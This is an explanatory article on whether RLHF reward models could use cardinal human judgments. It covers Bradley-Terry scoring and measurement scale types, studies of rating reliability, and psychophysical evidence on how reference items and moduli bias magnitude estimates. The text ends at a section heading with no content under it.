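# Reference items and ratio consistency in cardinal human judgments for reward models

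## What a reward model learns from human judgments, and what a cardinal judgment adds

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an AI system's answer to it and returns a single score for the answer. Developers fit it to human judgments, then train the AI system to give answers that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgments are nearly always ordinal, meaning that a person only picks the better of two answers. In a cardinal judgment, the person also says how much better it is, as a difference ("three points better"), a ratio ("twice as good") or an amount, such as a sum of money. Psychologists have collected ratio judgments of loudness and other sensations since the 1930s, and their findings on how reliable such numbers are bear on whether reward models could use them.

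### From choices to a training signal

Developers use human judgments because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls preference data a proxy signal for this reason. A rater sees a prompt and two answers, usually both sampled from the language model that the developers want to improve, and picks the better one. Some interfaces also let the rater grade how much better it is. The one for Anthropic's early Claude models had eight positions, from "A is far better" to "B is far better". But according to Lambert's course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone then reduces the grades to two labels, chosen and rejected, which discards the strength of the rater's preference.

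The reward model is a neural network whose scores start out arbitrary. For each pair of answers, training subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and converts the difference into a predicted probability that a rater would make the recorded choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the probability is 0.88 and the penalty falls to 0.13; if it trails by two points, the penalty is 2.13. Training adjusts the network to reduce the penalty, which raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's, most strongly where the scores contradict the label. The label records only which answer the rater chose, so a strong preference has the same effect on training as a slight one.

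After training on many such pairs, the network can also score answers that no rater has seen. This is necessary because the comparisons are sparse. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a typical dataset compares each answer with one other answer, once.

In the last stage, the language model answers many prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model to raise the average score, usually with a limit on how far it may drift from its starting point. Because the target is an average, a gain on one prompt can offset a loss on another. Both are measured in score points, but no human label specified how much improvement a point represents.

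### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The meaning of "how much better" depends on the type of scale the numbers are on. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information.

An ordinal scale permits any change to its numbers that keeps their order. The standard example is the hardness of minerals. A scratch test shows only which of two minerals is harder, so ranks of 1, 2 and 3 could become 1, 50 and 51 without losing information.

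An interval scale allows multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant, as when converting Centigrade to Fahrenheit. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Centigrade are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. On both scales the second gap is twice the first. But the ratio of the second temperature to the first is 2 in Centigrade and 1.36 in Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" has no meaning on an interval scale.

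A ratio scale has a true zero, and its values can be converted to another unit only by multiplying them by a positive constant, as when converting inches to feet. A plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in feet.

Stevens classed one of his own loudness scales as a ratio scale because listeners had produced it by judging the loudness ratios of pairs of tones. In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) argue that a scale's type depends on which other sets of numbers would represent the same observations equally well, not on how the observer arrived at the numbers. On that view, telling a rater to report ratios does not make the replies a ratio scale. The replies have to behave as ratios do, which an experiment can check.

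Graded labels give less information than cardinal judgments. "Much better" ranks above "slightly better", but by an unknown amount, and a mark of five out of five doesn't mean a response is five times as good as one with a mark of one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) proposes training on such grades so that the gap between two scores has the right size as well as the right sign, but the grades show only which gaps are larger.

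### The Bradley-Terry formula

The rule that turns a score gap into a probability is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. With r for the score of an answer, the probability that a rater chooses answer i over answer j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_j − r_i)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, so the zero point is arbitrary. An answer with a score of 4 is therefore not "twice as good" as one with a score of 2, because the same addition would make the scores 9 and 7.

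Ratios appear once the scores go through the exponential function. Writing v for exp(r), the formula becomes

P(i over j) = v_i / (v_i + v_j),

and the odds of choosing i over j, meaning the probability of i divided by the probability of j, are v_i / v_j. Adding a constant to every r multiplies every v by one and the same number, which is the only change a ratio scale permits. Taking logarithms gives the link between the two kinds of scale:

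log(v_i / v_j) = r_i − r_j.

Suppose raters choose A over B with odds of 2 to 1, and B over C with odds of 3 to 1. The score gaps are log 2 (0.69) and log 3 (1.10), which add up to log 6 (1.79). The model therefore predicts odds of 6 to 1 for A over C, or six choices in seven. Suppes and Zinnes prove that Bradley-Terry scores exist for a set of choice probabilities if and only if the odds multiply in this way for every three items.

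In the formula as it stands, doubling all the scores would change every probability except one half, so the scores r are fixed except for an added constant. Suppes and Zinnes call this a difference scale, which is stricter than an interval scale. Multiplying the score difference by an adjustable parameter makes r an interval scale, because the parameter can absorb any change of unit. But the ratios of v are then known only up to a power, so ratios of 2 and 3 could equally be 4 and 9. Suppes and Zinnes think only computational convenience can decide between such forms, though they see little sense in an extra parameter without a psychological meaning. The usual shorthand, which calls r an interval scale and exp(r) a ratio scale, holds as long as the unit of r stays fixed when one converts r to exp(r).

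A ratio judgment could thus be used directly in training. If a rater says that one answer is twice as good as another, and "twice" is a ratio of v, then the score gap should be ln 2, or about 0.69. Learning this from choices alone would take many repeated choices on the same pair. But "twice" may not be a ratio of v, since the rater may have some other quantity in mind, or may stretch or compress all ratios by a constant power. A willingness-to-pay label, the money a rater says the improvement is worth, would represent the score gap itself, with no logarithm.

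### When strength decides, and when order is enough

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a case in which the missing information changes the outcome. Two candidate models differ on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on the first, and Model B has better spelling and style on the other two.

| Prompt | Better model | Value of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
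| Medical advice | A | 100 |
| Wording, first prompt | B | 0.2 |
| Wording, second prompt | B | 0.2 |

Counting wins favours B by two to one. Adding up values favours A by 100 to 0.4.

More ordinal labels would not help. If one model is better on one prompt and a second model is better on another, two developers can agree about which answer is better on each prompt but prefer different models because they disagree about which prompt matters more. Their ordinal labels are identical, so any training method that uses only those labels must return the same model to both, and one of them gets the wrong model. No method can therefore find the preferred model in every case from ordinal labels alone. This result does not show how often a method will fail in practice.

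The problem arises only if training trades some prompts against others, and there is some evidence that it does. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on human choices without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. On those examples, the model fit the raters' choices less well, though its answers did not necessarily get worse.

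Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, quantify the possible damage by treating training as an election. The voters are users' queries, and the candidates are the strategies that a language model already has for answering them. The model cannot tell queries apart well enough to give each one its ideal strategy. Earlier work had shown that standard RLHF amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. With three candidates, a first place earns two points and a second place one. Suppose one strategy is worth 1, 1 and 0 on three queries, a second is worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, and a third is worth 0, 0 and 1. The second strategy has the highest total value, 2.3 against 2 for the first, but it ranks second on every query and so loses to the first by three points to four.

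Zhao and colleagues prove that for any training method, there is some objective on which a model trained on ordinal data falls short of the best available model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free labels. It is a worst-case result, and the shortfall may be smaller for real objectives. They also cite a result from voting theory that a small number of cardinal queries is enough to keep the shortfall within a constant factor, and that this number grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of candidates. But they add that the cardinal answers must be a good proxy for true value, and the theorem cannot show that human raters would give such answers.

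Picking the best of several answers to a single prompt requires only their order, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same pick as scores of 1, 2 and 300. Sun and colleagues build on this to argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, and that the Bradley-Terry model is one of several ways to do so. The argument is sound for selection among samples, but it does not carry over to training on an average across prompts. In the three-prompt case, shrinking the 100 to 0.3 preserves the order of all the values, yet Model B then wins by 0.4 to 0.3. Order would also be enough for a language model that could improve on every prompt independently, because it would never have to give up quality on one prompt to gain it on another.

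Even where strength of preference matters, cardinal judgments need not determine the scores completely. Whitfill and Slocum show that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt does not change which model comes out best, because every candidate model faces the same prompts. But the scores must use the same unit across prompts, so that a one-point gap is worth as much on the medical prompt as on the spelling prompt. Ordinal labels do not contain the information needed to set a common unit.

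### The reference item and the modulus

In magnitude estimation, the method that Stevens developed in the 1950s, a person gives each item a number in proportion to its perceived strength. Often the experimenter first presents a reference item and assigns it a number, so that the person can judge the other items as ratios to it. Mertens (2021) describes a version in which the reference gets an arbitrary 10. In the version that Hanover College describes, the reference gets 20, and a stimulus that seems twice as intense should get 40.

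The reference item is the tone, light or text against which people judge the others, and the modulus is the number that the experimenter assigns to it. Usage is loose, and Hanover College, for example, applies "modulus" to the stimulus itself. The experimenter chooses the item and the number separately, and can change a tone's number from 10 to 100 or assign the same number to a fainter tone. Bernasconi and Seri note in *What are we estimating* that the reference item can also stay the same throughout a session or vary between trials.

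For a perfectly proportional judge, the choice of reference item and modulus would not matter. Suppose three answers have true values in the ratio 1:2:4. If the weakest is the reference item and the modulus is 10, the judge reports 10, 20 and 40. Raising the modulus to 100 changes the reports to 100, 200 and 400. If the strongest is the reference item and the modulus is 10, the reports are 2.5, 5 and 10. Each change multiplies all the reports by the same factor, which cancels in every ratio and therefore in every score difference. Each prompt could even have its own reference item, provided that "twice as good" means the same step in value on every prompt.

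Real judges may not be like this, and the case for cardinal labels depends on how far they depart from it. Does a new reference item, or a new modulus, do more than multiply all the reported numbers by a common factor? Are the reported ratios consistent, so that someone who calls A twice as good as B, and B three times as good as C, also calls A six times as good as C? If people fail either test, is that evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, which is fitted to choices and not to reported ratios?

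## Ways of asking how much better one answer is, and how repeatable the replies are

### The formats

In a point rating, the rater sees one answer and picks a category. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) showed raters a German sentence, one English translation and five options from "very bad" to "very good". The result is a whole number from 1 to 5. The scale is ordinal because the format doesn't ensure that the steps between options are equal.

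For a graded preference, the rater sees two answers side by side. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offered five options: A much better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better and B much better. Researchers can code these from −2 to 2. Zero then means no preference, but the grades are still ordinal.

With a slider, raters mark a point on a line instead of choosing a category. In *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP*, Belz and Kow (2011) gave raters one text and an unmarked line, in some experiments with a frowning face at one end and a smiling face at the other. The software converted the pointer's position to a number from 0 to 100. Their earlier *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (2010) describes a slider for comparing two texts. The rater drags it towards the better text, and further for a stronger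 preference. Slider positions form an interval scale if the rater treats equal distances as equal differences in quality, which the format allows but does not ensure. A rater who has already placed one answer near the end of the line also has no room to show that another is far better.

In magnitude estimation with a fixed modulus, the rater scores each new answer in proportion to a reference answer that already has a number. With a free modulus, the rater chooses the number for the first answer and scores the rest in proportion to it. Each rater then has their own unit, which researchers have to remove before pooling the numbers, for example by dividing each rater's numbers by their geometric mean.

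In a direct ratio judgment, the rater sees two answers and reports that A is, for example, three times as good as B, without scoring either one separately. Like magnitude estimation, this format assumes a ratio scale, which requires a true zero. Loudness has a true zero, silence, but it is less clear what an answer of zero quality would be. A dangerous answer may be worse than none, in which case "twice as good" has no meaning.

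Finally, a rater can state their willingness to pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. This amount has a true zero (indifference) and a familiar unit, so four dollars is twice two dollars whatever the prompt. But a dollar may matter less to a rich rater than to a poor one, so the unit may not be the same across people.

### Early measurements of repeatability

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) noted that early projects on summarization and language modelling trained on pairwise choices whose reliability nobody had evaluated. Machine translation researchers had more reason to check, because an attempt to train a system on 148,000 ratings from users of an e-commerce site had failed. The ratings were on a five-star scale, and their unreliability was the suspected cause.

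Kreutzer and colleagues therefore compared ratings and choices on the same 400 pairs of machine translations of TED talks, selected for similar length but different quality. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time on the five-point scale, and fourteen chose between the two in each pair, with "no preference" as a third option. A quarter of the material appeared twice. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

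Between raters, alpha was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for choices. It rose to 0.28 for ratings when the researchers standardized each person's numbers to correct for strict and lenient raters. People agreed better with themselves, at 0.40 on average for ratings and 0.51 for choices, and with so few raters the difference between the formats was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Asking for a number instead of a choice thus reduced reliability only a little, but reliability was low in both formats. Some raters were far more consistent than others, and among the eight most self-consistent, alpha between raters reached 0.51 for standardized ratings.

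Kreutzer and colleagues also fit one reward model directly to the average standardized ratings and another to the choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. They correlated each model's scores with the number of edits needed to turn each translation into a human one, so a more negative correlation is better. The correlation was −0.22 for the model trained on ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on choices. Translation systems trained with these reward models gained 1.1 and 0.8 points respectively on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. A similar gap in correlation, −0.26 against −0.13, appeared when an automatic metric supplied the labels instead of human raters, so these results do not show that human ratings are more trustworthy than human choices. More likely, the model trained on ratings did better because a numerical target holds more information per label or suited this training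 procedure better.

Belz and Kow measured how well individual ratings repeat. Twenty-two university staff rated computer-generated and human-written weather forecasts on a seven-point scale, then rated them again later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66 for clarity and 0.70 for readability. Eight linguistics students rated 112 image descriptions twice with the 0–100 slider, and their ratings correlated at 0.67 for adequacy and 0.59 for fluency. At a correlation of 0.7, one set of ratings accounts for about half the variation in the other. We cannot tell from these figures which format repeats better, because the texts and raters differed. Averages were much steadier than single ratings. When separate groups rated the same texts with the two formats, the text-generation systems' average scores had correlations between 0.82 and 0.96.

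The two-text slider improved raters' self-consistency on clarity but not on fluency. Ten raters used it to compare versions of Wikipedia passages with the human-written originals, while another ten rated the passages one at a time from 1 to 5. Self-agreement on clarity, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.69 with the slider and 0.53 with the ratings. On fluency, it was 0.71 with the slider and 0.72 with the ratings. Kendall's W uses only ranks, so it does not show whether raters moved the pointer equally far each time.

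Novikova and colleagues (2018), in *RankME*, tested magnitude estimation on 100 outputs from each of three text-generation systems, with three crowd workers per output. Some judgments used a six-point scale and some used magnitude estimation against a reference sentence with a preset number. Others used RankME, in which workers give such numbers while ranking the competing outputs against each other. Agreement between workers, as an intraclass correlation (1 is perfect), was highest with RankME:

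| Criterion | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

These figures come from tasks that asked about one criterion at a time. When workers judged all three criteria in one task, agreement on overall quality fell to 0.02, 0.22 and 0.10, so whether they judged the criteria together or separately mattered at least as much as the kind of number they gave. The organizers of a contest between text-generation systems adopted the method and had workers rank five outputs at a time, according to *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019).

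RankME is weak evidence about ratios, however. The study measured agreement between workers, not whether a worker would give the same number again. Novikova and colleagues also got the same ranking of systems when they reduced the RankME numbers to wins, losses and ties, so the ranking did not depend on how large the ratios were.

### Newer measurements

The texts in those studies came from systems far weaker than current ones. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, and ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time: 74% (34 of 46) where they had first said "much better" and 59% (17 of 29) where they had said "slightly better". With so few comparisons, chance could explain that difference. If it is real, the grade indicates how far to trust the label, even if it does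 not measure how much better the answer is. The researchers used it this way, keeping only the "much better" pairs for their reward model. Their retest measured only whether people preferred the same answer again, not whether they gave it the same grade.

Evidence from other recent studies is mixed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even qualified evaluators often contradicted themselves when comparing complex, high-quality answers. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports intraclass correlations among human raters of 0.90 for open-ended answers and 0.93 for summaries, on a scale from 0 to 5. An intraclass correlation depends on how much the items differ in quality and on whether it is calculated for one rater or for the average of a panel. The gap between these figures and the 0.23 from 2018 therefore does not prove that raters have become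 more reliable.

Most existing preference data cannot show how repeatable a rater's replies are. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), datasets typically contain prompts, answers and labels, but not always reliable rater IDs. Without IDs, researchers cannot tell whether conflicting labels came from one person who changed their mind or two people who disagree.

### Scoring against comparing

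A score seems to contain more information than a choice, because two scores can be converted into a choice but not the reverse. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each of seven experiments, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items. They converted the numbers into choices and counted errors.

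| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
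| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

(Taglines and search results have no true answer, so "error" there means disagreement between workers.)

Comparing two items was faster and more accurate than scoring them in every task, so people evidently do not compare items by scoring each and checking which score is higher. But a comparison gives one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 gives more, so a larger number of noisy scores might still work better.

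To find out when, Shah and colleagues modelled a score as the true value plus random noise with standard deviation σ_c. They modelled a choice as the sign of the true difference plus noise with standard deviation σ_o. This is Thurstone's model, a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model. With n judgments spread evenly over d items, the smallest achievable worst-case squared error per item is

d σ_c² / n

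for scores. For choices, it is d σ_o² / n times a factor that depends on how far apart the true values are relative to the noise. Both errors shrink at the same rate as judgments accumulate, so the better format depends on the noise and not on the budget. The theorem does not supply a usable threshold, though, because its upper and lower limits for that factor are at least 400,000-fold apart. Shah and colleagues advise measuring the noise in both formats first, on a few questions with known answers. Such questions are easy to find for distances between cities, but harder to find for the quality of an AI answer.

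They also estimated the true amounts from five workers per format, with the estimates and the truth both rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Choices gave about half the squared error of scores for city distances (0.17 against 0.33) and a similar error for spelling mistakes (0.36 against 0.35). Choices can therefore estimate relative amounts better than direct statements of those amounts can, if the noise roughly follows the assumed model. However, the scores in these experiments were absolute, not ratios to a reference item.

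*The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) assumes the opposite, that ratings are cheaper than comparisons, and recommends combining the two. Ratings quickly give a rough ordering of the items, and comparisons then separate the best ones, which ratings don't reliably distinguish.

### Combining numbers from different raters

Training data usually come from many raters, and averaging is the obvious way to combine their numbers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) argue in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that an average of point ratings can misrepresent what the raters prefer, because it treats the steps of an ordinal scale as equal. They cite a survey of 38 papers with such ratings, of which 31 made this assumption and only one justified it.

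Even if the steps are equal, rounding can reverse a preference. Suppose a rater values system X's two answers at 2.9 each and system Y's at 2.1 and 3.1, then rounds each value up to a whole number. X has the higher true average, 2.9 to Y's 2.6, but its ratings average 3 and Y's average 3.5. Such a reversal can occur only when the true averages are less than one point apart, which is common when developers compare a system with a slightly improved version of it.

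A slider removes most of the rounding, but it does not make raters' scores comparable. If one person uses the whole line from 0 to 100 and another stays between 40 and 60, the first has more influence on the average difference between two answers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a proof that numbers from different people can be averaged safely if everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and gives them the same values. A single arbitrary reference item, as in magnitude estimation, is not provably enough, because an interval scale needs two shared points to fix its zero and unit. A ratio scale already has a fixed zero, so one reference item would be enough if raters agreed on how good it is. The objection to using a single reference item is therefore weaker if people's replies really are ratios.

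In translation, everyone can be shown a best and a worst answer, but a request for a story has no single best answer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had people judge stories written by humans and by GPT-3 models of several sizes, and listed five preferences between these sources that they expected from earlier work. Averaging five-point ratings recovered two of these preferences, while asking people how likely they were to prefer one source's stories to another's recovered all five.

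Wang and Shah (2018) prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that a person's ratings can contain usable information beyond their order, contrary to what some researchers conclude. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Each reviewer may distort the true values in any way that preserves their order. Since neither reviewer has seen both items, a method restricted to rankings has none to use and can only guess which item is better, with a 50% chance of being right.

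Picking the item with the higher score is not always better than guessing. Suppose the items are worth 0.8 and 0.2, one reviewer is accurate, and the other adds 1 to everything. The lenient reviewer's item always gets the higher score, so this rule is right half the time. But the gap between the scores is 1.6 when the lenient reviewer has the better item (1.8 against 0.2) and only 0.4 when that reviewer has the worse one (1.2 against 0.8). Wang and Shah exploit this by choosing the higher-scored item with a probability that grows with the gap g, for example

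½ (1 + g / (1 + g)).

This method is right 81% of the time when the lenient reviewer has the better item and 36% of the time otherwise, for an average of 58%. It provably beats guessing for every pair of values and every order-preserving distortion, and the result extends to rankings of many items.

The advantage can be small. In a simulation with one reviewer biased in this way, the method made 9% fewer errors than guessing. With two accurate reviewers, it made 25% fewer, but trusting the scores would have removed all errors. Wang and Shah limit their argument to careful work such as peer review, because in quick online tasks a person's scores may not even match their own ranking. The method recovers which item is better, not by how much, so the result is a reason to keep the scores but not evidence that they are ratios.

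### Repeatable numbers and valid ratios

Suppose a rater says "twice as good" whenever one answer is clearly better than another. This rater calls A twice as good as B, B twice as good as C, and A twice as good as C, and gives the same replies in a retest a week later. The replies are perfectly repeatable, but they cannot all be correct ratios, because the first two imply that A is four times as good as C. A rater whose replies scatter around the correct ratio does badly on a retest, yet the average of many such replies may be accurate.

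The usual statistics can also fail to detect a change in ratios. If a rater adds 50 to every number on the second occasion, the retest correlation is still 1. But ratings of 10 and 20 become 60 and 70, and the ratio between them drops from 2 to 1.17.

Retests are better at finding replies that don't reflect a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters from a dataset of harm ratings, and the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of the prompts. Inconsistent raters therefore add more than random noise that averages out. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a retest cannot detect a difference in what raters are judging. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will repeat their answers.

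Ratings of how similar two AI answers are fit this pattern. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters were highly consistent when they rated the same pair again in reverse order after a long delay. But agreement between raters (alpha) was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.61 for similarity of form, which leaves less to interpretation.

Testing whether replies are ratios therefore requires changing the reference item or modulus, or checking whether the ratios multiply consistently (A/B times B/C should equal A/C), rather than only repeating the same questions.

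## How the reference item and its assigned number shift ratio judgments

Most experiments on reference items have used tones, lights and weights, because researchers can measure the physical intensity of each one. Stevens summarized the results of magnitude estimation in a power law. If S is the physical intensity of a stimulus, its perceived strength is

ψ = c S^β.

The exponent β depends on the sense, while the constant c depends only on the unit of the numbers. Stevens's exponent for loudness was about 0.6, so a tone with ten times the sound pressure should seem about four times as loud. His exponent for heaviness was 1.45, so doubling a weight should make it seem 2.7 times as heavy.

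A person who judges tone a against reference tone w should then report

R = ψ_a / ψ_w = (S_a / S_w)^β.

The constant c cancels, so a new reference or modulus should leave the exponent β unchanged. If the fitted β changes with the reference, people are not simply reporting the same ratios in a new unit.

### What moves the exponent

The exponents depended on many details of the experiment. Poulton (1967), in *Population norms of top sensory magnitudes and S. S. Stevens' exponents*, compared 21 of Stevens's exponents with the stimulus range used to measure each one (the strongest stimulus divided by the weakest). Electric shock had an exponent of 3.5 and a threefold range, while the brightness of a small disc of light had an exponent of 0.33 and a millionfold range. The rank correlation across all 21 was −0.60, from which Poulton concluded that range alone accounts for 36% of the variance in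 the exponents.

That figure is rough because it comes from squaring a rank correlation. The comparison is also between different senses, and if those that handle a wide range of intensities have low exponents for biological reasons, the same correlation would appear without any bias in the judgments. Experiments that vary the range within one sense avoid this problem. Bernasconi and Seri review them and find that a wider range usually gives a smaller exponent, although most of the evidence is group averages and the few studies of individuals disagree.

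Besides range, Poulton lists several influences: which stimulus serves as the reference, how far the next stimulus is from it, how large a number the reference is assigned (the modulus), and which numbers people may use. Closeness to the detection threshold also matters, because judgments of very faint stimuli depart from the power law.

According to Bernasconi and Seri, the exponent tends to be largest when the reference is near the middle of the range and smaller when it is near either end. Engen and Levy found this in 1955 with 60 people who judged weights and lights, and later studies found the same pattern. A reference near the middle therefore makes the same pair of stimuli seem further apart.

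### Judgments far from the reference

Hellman and Zwislocki (1961), in *Some Factors Affecting the Estimation of Loudness*, varied both the reference tone and its number. Part of their data appears in Zwislocki and Goodman (1980), *Absolute scaling of sensory magnitudes*. Nine people judged the loudness of a 1,000-hertz tone against references 40, 60, 70, 80 and 90 decibels above the threshold of hearing, and the reference was always called 10. Every 20 decibels is a tenfold increase in sound pressure, so by Stevens's exponent the loudest reference is about 32 times as loud as the faintest. A soft tone should therefore get a number about 32 times smaller when the loudest reference is called 10 than when the faintest is.

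For tones louder than the reference, the five sets of judgments differed by roughly constant factors, as they should. But the further a tone was below the reference, the less its number depended on which reference people had heard.

Stevens's own data from 1956 show a similar pattern. Sixteen people judged tones against a 30-decibel reference assigned the number 1, and then against a 120-decibel reference assigned 100. With an exponent of 0.6, the first set of numbers should be five times the second at every sound level. The judgments followed the expected ratios near each reference, but further away both sets moved towards a single curve.

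Zwislocki and Goodman explain the drift by supposing that people already have a sense of which numbers suit which loudnesses. An experimenter can override this sense for loudnesses near the reference, but it still guides judgments further away. They cite an experiment in which Ward played people a 56-decibel tone at the start of a session and called it 10. The tone then came up repeatedly without its label, and by the end people called it 2.08 on average, almost exactly its value on the curve towards which Stevens's data had drifted.

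This explanation also fits Hellman and Zwislocki's main conclusion that only certain pairs of reference level and reference number gave a reasonably unbiased loudness curve. People might call a loud tone 100 without being told to, but they would not call it 1. If this explanation is right, researchers cannot treat the reference number as an arbitrary unit and choose it separately from the reference item.

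### Three references for the same nine stimuli

The most detailed test of the reference's position is Fagot and Pokorny (1989), *Bias effects on magnitude and ratio estimation power function exponents*. Twelve people judged nine tones and nine weights in two sessions a week apart. The tones ranged from 30 to 78 decibels above threshold in equal steps, and the weights from 75 to 500 grams in equal ratios. The third, fifth and seventh stimuli in each series served in turn as the reference, always called 100. People judged each of the other eight stimuli against it six times, and the first round counted as practice.

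Fagot and Pokorny fitted exponents to each person's judgments separately. This matters because averages over people often follow the power law better than the individuals do. They first assumed that people report ratios correctly, then added a bias that depended on the reference. The average exponents were as follows:

| Reference | Loudness, no bias assumed | Loudness, bias modelled | Heaviness, no bias assumed | Heaviness, bias modelled |
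|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third of nine | 0.26 | 0.35 | 1.41 | 1.45 |
| Fifth | 0.42 | 0.38 | 1.44 | 1.47 |
| Seventh | 0.39 | 0.37 | 1.24 | 1.48 |

An exponent of 0.26 means that a tenfold increase in sound pressure makes a tone 1.8 times as loud, while an exponent of 0.42 makes it 2.6 times as loud. The tones and listeners were the same, so the difference comes from the reference (or from the order of the blocks, which Fagot and Pokorny only partly varied). Once they modelled the bias, the same increase made a tone 2.2 to 2.4 times as loud.

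Heaviness judgments were less sensitive to the reference than loudness judgments. When a weight was doubled, people judged it to be 2.4 to 2.7 times as heavy before the correction, depending on the reference, and 2.7 to 2.8 times as heavy afterwards. The reference accounted for 29% of the variance in the uncorrected exponents for loudness but only 3% for heaviness.

Differences between people were larger than either effect, accounting for 53% of the variance in the uncorrected exponents for loudness and 87% for heaviness. Even in an analysis designed to remove the bias, individual loudness exponents ranged from 0.25 to 0.63. At those extremes, one person would report a tenfold increase in sound pressure as 1.8 times as loud and another as 4.3 times.

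### How a bias can cancel

The correction rests on a simple assumption. When a person judges item a against reference w, the report is the true ratio multiplied by a bias:

R_aw = b × (ψ_a / ψ_w).

The bias b may differ from one reference to another. It may also have one value for items above the reference and another for items below it, but it doesn't depend on how far above or below they are. If items a and c are both above the reference, the same b appears in both reports. Dividing one report by the other removes it, along with the reference itself:

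R_aw / R_cw = ψ_a / ψ_c.

Fagot and Pokorny call this the ratio-of-ratios condition. It implies that the quotient should be the same for any reference, as long as both items are on the same side of it.

Suppose the reference is worth 1 and three other items are worth 4, 2 and 0.5. A judge's bias multiplies the values of items above the reference by 0.8 and those below it by 1.25, so the judge reports 3.2, 1.6 and 0.625. The ratio of the first two reports is 3.2 / 1.6 = 2, which is correct. But the ratio of the first to the third is 3.2 / 0.625 ≈ 5.1, when the true ratio is 8. The biases do not cancel in the second comparison because the items are on opposite sides of the reference.

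One way to avoid the error is to choose a reference that is worse than every item or better than every item. Another is to estimate the bias with a second reference. In the example, the judge could compare both the 0.5 item and the original reference with the item worth 4. Both are below it, so the two reports have the same bias, which cancels when the first is divided by the second, giving the correct ratio of 0.5. The judge directly reported this ratio as 0.625, so the bias is 0.625 / 0.5 = 1.25.

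A constant bias can look like a changed exponent. The uncorrected power law has no term for bias, so any curve fitted to the reports gives a ratio of 1 for two identical stimuli. In the example, a report of 3.2 for an item worth 4 implies that the judge raises true ratios to the power 0.84, while a report of 1.6 for an item worth 2 implies a power of 0.68, although the judge has not compressed the ratios at all. The fitted exponent depends on how many items lie above or below the reference and how far away they are, so moving the reference can change it even when the true exponent stays the same.

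Fagot and Pokorny's results suggest that much of the reference effect on loudness is of this kind. All twelve people's judgments departed significantly from the power law without the bias terms, for both loudness and heaviness. When the bias terms were included, the choice of reference accounted for essentially none of the variance in exponents.

The correction works less well than the table suggests. Fagot and Pokorny estimated the biases from the same reports they then corrected, which makes a good fit easier to obtain. They also ran an analysis that needs no bias estimates, because it uses only quotients of items on the same side of the reference. In that analysis, the loudness exponents for the three references were 0.37, 0.44 and 0.39. Their spread was 0.07, compared with 0.16 in the uncorrected data and 0.03 with estimated biases. The heaviness exponents were 1.44, 1.37 and 1.23, a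 spread as wide as in the uncorrected data. None of these differences was statistically significant, but a study of twelve people could easily miss a moderate effect.

### A constant bias and a changed exponent

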